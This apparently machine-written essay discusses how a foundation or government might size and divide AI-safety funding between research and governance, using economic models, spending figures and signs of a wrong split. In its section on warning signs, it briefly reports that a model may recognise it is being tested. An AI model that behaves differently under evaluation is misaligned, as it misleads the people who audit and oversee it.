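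## Applying the split to a real budget

A foundation or ministry has to set its total budget before it can divide the money. It can then find out what other funders already pay for, compare what the next dollar would buy in each area, choose a split, and watch for signs that the split was wrong.

### How large should the total be?

For a government, the most detailed answer comes from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the value that US agencies put on a life when they judge safety rules, about 10 million dollars. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year of US output per head. The best level of spending satisfies

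s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to lowering the risk, η the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ the risk itself, and V the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Average US consumption was 56,000 dollars in 2023, so V is about 180. Jones takes a risk of 1 percent over two decades and supposes that η is at least 0.01:

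0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

The country should then spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

In the fuller version of the model, money can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. If the danger arrives after ten years, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of them. Jones doesn't insist on these values. He ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges:

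| What the simulations assume | Average best share of GDP | Cases with at least 1% | Cases with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of up to 2%, only people alive today count | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| The same, plus one future generation as large as today's population | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk of up to 10%, only people alive today count | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

One percent of US GDP is more than 310 billion dollars a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

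The main objection is that nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes. The 65.1 percent is a share of the combinations Jones chose to draw, not the probability that spending 1 percent would be right. With his central values, the first dollar brings about three dollars of benefit. If money were only a fifth as effective as he assumes, the best budget would be zero.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, instead questions the value Jones would put on a life. She estimates that the US spends a generous 3 billion dollars on protection against asteroids, which could also kill everyone, and that this lowers the ten-year risk to the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly 750,000 dollars each. This is a tenth of the value Jones would use, and at that value his first dollar of spending would no longer pay for itself. But as Chevalier allows,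 voters may misjudge small probabilities, so her figure is better evidence of what a legislature would approve than of what the protection is worth.

The total also doesn't have to consist of grants. Jones compares it with the 4 percent of GDP that the US "spent" on Covid-19, which was mostly lost output. Danial Lashkari of the New York Federal Reserve points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for lowering AI risk also affect AI development. If a country lost half a percent of GDP by slowing its developers, that loss would count towards the total.

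A foundation faces a different comparison because it can also fund other causes. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (OOMs are powers of ten), noted that some charities save a life in a poor country for about 5,000 dollars. At that price, 100 million dollars saves 20,000 people. With a world population of 8 billion, the same money would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 400,000 to save as many people on average. A foundation that expects a smaller reduction and gives no weight to future generations should fund health care.

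Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They describe that share as comparable to spending on capabilities, but don't derive it from a formula. Their research topics include tests for dangerous abilities and ways to assess risk, so part of the third would pay for tools that regulators need. They also want regulators to have far more money and talent, but give no figure.

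### What others already spend

The corrected model divides one budget as if nobody else were spending. Suppose others already pay 300 million dollars for research and 60 million for governance, and research should get 42 percent of the total, the best share in the model when developers are reluctant. A newcomer with 40 million should put all of it into governance, and would have no reason to fund research until its budget passed about 350 million.

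Published figures give only a rough idea of the real amounts:

| Who pays | Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funders, 2024 | Just over 100 million dollars | "AI safety", with no definition | Probably most work inside companies |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 6% of research computing in one week | Safety research | Salaries, and work that serves safety and capability equally |
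| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About 40 million dollars planned over five months | Grants for technical safety research | Its other grants, including those for governance |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | 15 million pounds at launch | The Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers | The institute's own staff and tests |
| US Congress, 2026 | At least 55 million dollars for the standards institute | AI research and standards of all kinds | Any separate amount for catastrophic risk |
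| Anthropic, 2026 | A commitment of 200 million dollars | Work with governments on AI's effects on the economy and society | Rules and audits against catastrophe |

The first figure is second-hand, from Impatient_Longtermist's post. Open Philanthropy, a large American donor, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The 200 million dollar figure appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

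Anthropic's computing figure comes from its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety's share of computing was higher, at 12 percent, for research that AI systems carried out themselves, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Both figures are conservative because when computing helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability. They also leave out safety work that relies more on people than on computing, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out.

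Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 5.93 billion dollars of computing in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about 360 million dollars, and a third would be almost 2 billion. This calculation applies one week's share to a six-month bill that also includes ordinary office use of Claude, so it could easily be wrong by half. Even so, one company may have spent more on computing for safety in six months than the 2024 estimate gives for the whole world in a year. Spending has probably grown a great deal, but the two figures must also be based on different definitions of safety.

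Investors know little more. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no total for safety research and called the returns on it unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic says the outside evaluators it plans to admit will monitor key measurements such as how it divides its computing, so a funder may eventually get independently checked figures.

Governance effort is harder to add up, because much of it sits in the ordinary budgets of legislatures, courts and company legal departments. A million dollars of advocacy also buys less when opponents can spend a hundred times as much. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to back candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Governments don't necessarily make up the difference.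 Chevalier notes that the 2026 US budgets kept asteroid defence at its previous level but cut spending on AI risk.

A funder could count people instead of dollars, by asking the main companies, agencies and charities how many staff work full time on catastrophic risk and what they work on. The funder then wouldn't have to put a price on computing, and would see more quickly which jobs nobody is doing.

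### What the next dollar buys

A donor needs to know the effect of spending a little more, which totals of past spending don't show. For research, that effect may be changing quickly. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, AI agents worked on an unsolved safety problem without step-by-step guidance. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, they were judged by how much of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one they could close. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong one 80, those results would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4.

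People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' methods did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic's August 2026 paper on automated researchers went further and included fixes for ten known alignment failures. But people had already described those failures well, and an agent that can fix them may not help find failures that are still unknown.

If research labour becomes cheap, other steps will hold research up. Suppose running experiments takes 80 percent of a project's time and checking the results takes 20 percent. Agents that ran experiments ten times as fast would make the whole project only 3.6 times as fast, and even instant experiments would make it only five times as fast unless checking also sped up. Anthropic has already met this problem in programming, where human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

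A research grant that mainly pays salaries could therefore be out of date before it ends. The money might buy more if spent on computing time, access to large models, and a few experienced people who choose the problems and check the answers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital such as chips. A funder could do the same with its grantees. If their spending on computing rises much faster than their spending on salaries and they keep producing results, labour has stopped being the main constraint.

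Cheaper research does not by itself justify giving research a larger share, since doubling research productivity hardly changed the best split in the corrected model. Cheap researchers also work on both safety and capability. Safety received 12 percent of the computing used for AI-run research, which is mildly encouraging because it was twice safety's share of the total. The other 88 percent went to work that Anthropic counts as capability.

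The value of the next dollar spent on governance depends on where it goes. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules in September 2026. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* described Congress that summer as keen to act but failing to. The safest use of the money is probably to help make the state laws work, by training auditors and advising the offices that will read their reports. The main risk to this spending is that a federal law could override the state laws.

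Funding work on federal policy can be worth as much as funding state audits, even when it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose 10 million dollars would raise the chance of a common rule on speed by one percentage point. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays arrival by at most a year lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent, so the grant would lower the risk by 0.28 percentage points on average. If the same sum spent on state audits lowered cumulative hazard by 0.01, it would lower the risk by about 0.25 points. A single election or accident could reverse this order, which is a reason to keep some money in reserve. American private foundations pay a tax on money they spend on lobbying, so they usually fund policy research and training and leave campaigns to other donors.

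### What people recommend, and what they assume

Some people would put research first. *Against racing to AGI* describes a view, popular with leading AI companies, that developers should solve alignment and then build only aligned systems. It adds that people who hold this view tend to treat alignment as a technical computer science problem. In the corrected model, putting research first makes sense only if developers adopt safety methods voluntarily and safety research has little capability spillover. The people most confident about voluntary adoption often run the companies that would have to adopt the methods. They know their own plans best, but they also benefit if no rule requires adoption.

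The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for more than two decades, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from its governance team, argues for building the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. In the corrected model, putting governance first makes sense only if research is weak and a campaign for a halt has a fair chance of success. If research is weak and rules only spread its results, even the best split lowers the risk only from 75 to 73 percent. MIRI's case therefore depends more on the chance of winning a halt than on the weakness of research, and there is less evidence about that chance than about any other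 part of the case.

Supporters of pacing want both rules and research, so that the rules slow development while safety researchers catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter on pacing, according to Transformer. But Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its business plan depends on AI that improves itself. Pacing relies on rules and research being complements, and on research being productive enough to use the extra time.

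Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also want both. They propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress is slow, so that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on a law. They expect extreme governance measures to be needed if safety remains too difficult, so a decade of disappointing research would move them closer to MIRI's position.

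Others would spend little on either. Some of them think the risk is small and doubt the surveys that suggest otherwise. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who complains that the best-known survey asks many of its questions from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". This is a fair criticism of the survey, but it affects how much to spend more than how to divide it. In the corrected model, the starting hazard multiplies everything else, so optimists and pessimists who agree on the other numbers should divide their money the same way. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent and thought developers were reluctant could still cut it to about half a percent with an even split. At Jones's value of a life, that reduction would be worth about 50,000 dollars to each American. To justify spending almost nothing, a sceptic has to believe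 that the risk is far below 1 percent or that the money would not reduce it.

Other people think the direct effect of regulation is harmful. If they are right about that but wrong about the risk, they should move money to research rather than keep it.

| Position | What must be true in the corrected model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research first | Developers adopt methods unprompted, and spillover is small | Developers leave proven methods unused |
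| A halt first | Research is weak, and money can win strong rules | New methods work on the largest models, or years of campaigning win no binding limit |
| Pacing with research | Rules spread safety methods, and researchers use the extra time well | A slower year brings little new safety knowledge |
| Little of either | The starting hazard is tiny, or spending doesn't lower it | Serious accidents that a known precaution would have prevented |

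A funder with no firm view can start near an even split, since the corrected model punishes moderate errors only lightly. A foundation with 50 million dollars a year might begin like this. The amounts are a judgement, not an output of the formula:

| Use | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Tests that auditors and regulators can run | 12 |
| Alignment research outside the companies, mostly for computing time and reviewers | 10 |
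| Training auditors and helping states enforce their laws | 12 |
| Ways to verify limits on computing between companies and between countries | 8 |
| Reserve for political openings | 8 |

Research gets 44 percent if the tests count as research. Companies already pay for work that improves their products, so both research lines should go to topics that companies have little reason to fund.

### Signs that the split is wrong

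Developers might ignore the safety methods that a funder has paid for. If a survey finds that only one developer in five uses a typical method after two years, the remedy depends on the reason. If the method takes too much computing, engineers may be able to reduce the amount it needs. If the computing is manageable but developers fear falling behind rivals, the funder should move money to work on a rule that requires every developer to use the method. If the method fails on large models, as the agents' findings partly did in April, developers are right to ignore it, and the funder should support a different line of research. Moving money to governance before finding out why developers ignore a method could lead to a law that requires a useless one.

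Rules may also take effect before auditors have tests that can show whether developers obey them. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a model's potential to know that it is being tested as a "significant limitation" on judging its safety. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. One sign of this problem would be a year in which every developer passes its audit but serious incidents continue. A funder that sees this should stop paying for new rules and pay for better tests. This would count in the budget as a shift from governance to research, although it strengthens governance. In the meantime, regulators could require developers to show that their systems are safe, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggest, so that the lack of a test delays a developer instead of excusing it.

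The third danger is that safety grants mainly produce more capable AI. A funder can ask grantees which teams used their results first. If product teams adopted most of the results within months and safety teams hardly used them, the grants probably subsidised capability. Since grantees may relabel their work, a funder could adopt Anthropic's accounting rule and count any project that serves safety and capability equally as capability work. If less than half of its research budget counts as safety under that rule, it should move new grants towards topics with little spillover into capability, such as tests for hidden misbehaviour. If good projects of that kind run out, the rest of the money should support rules that slow development, because they also reduce the harm from results already published.
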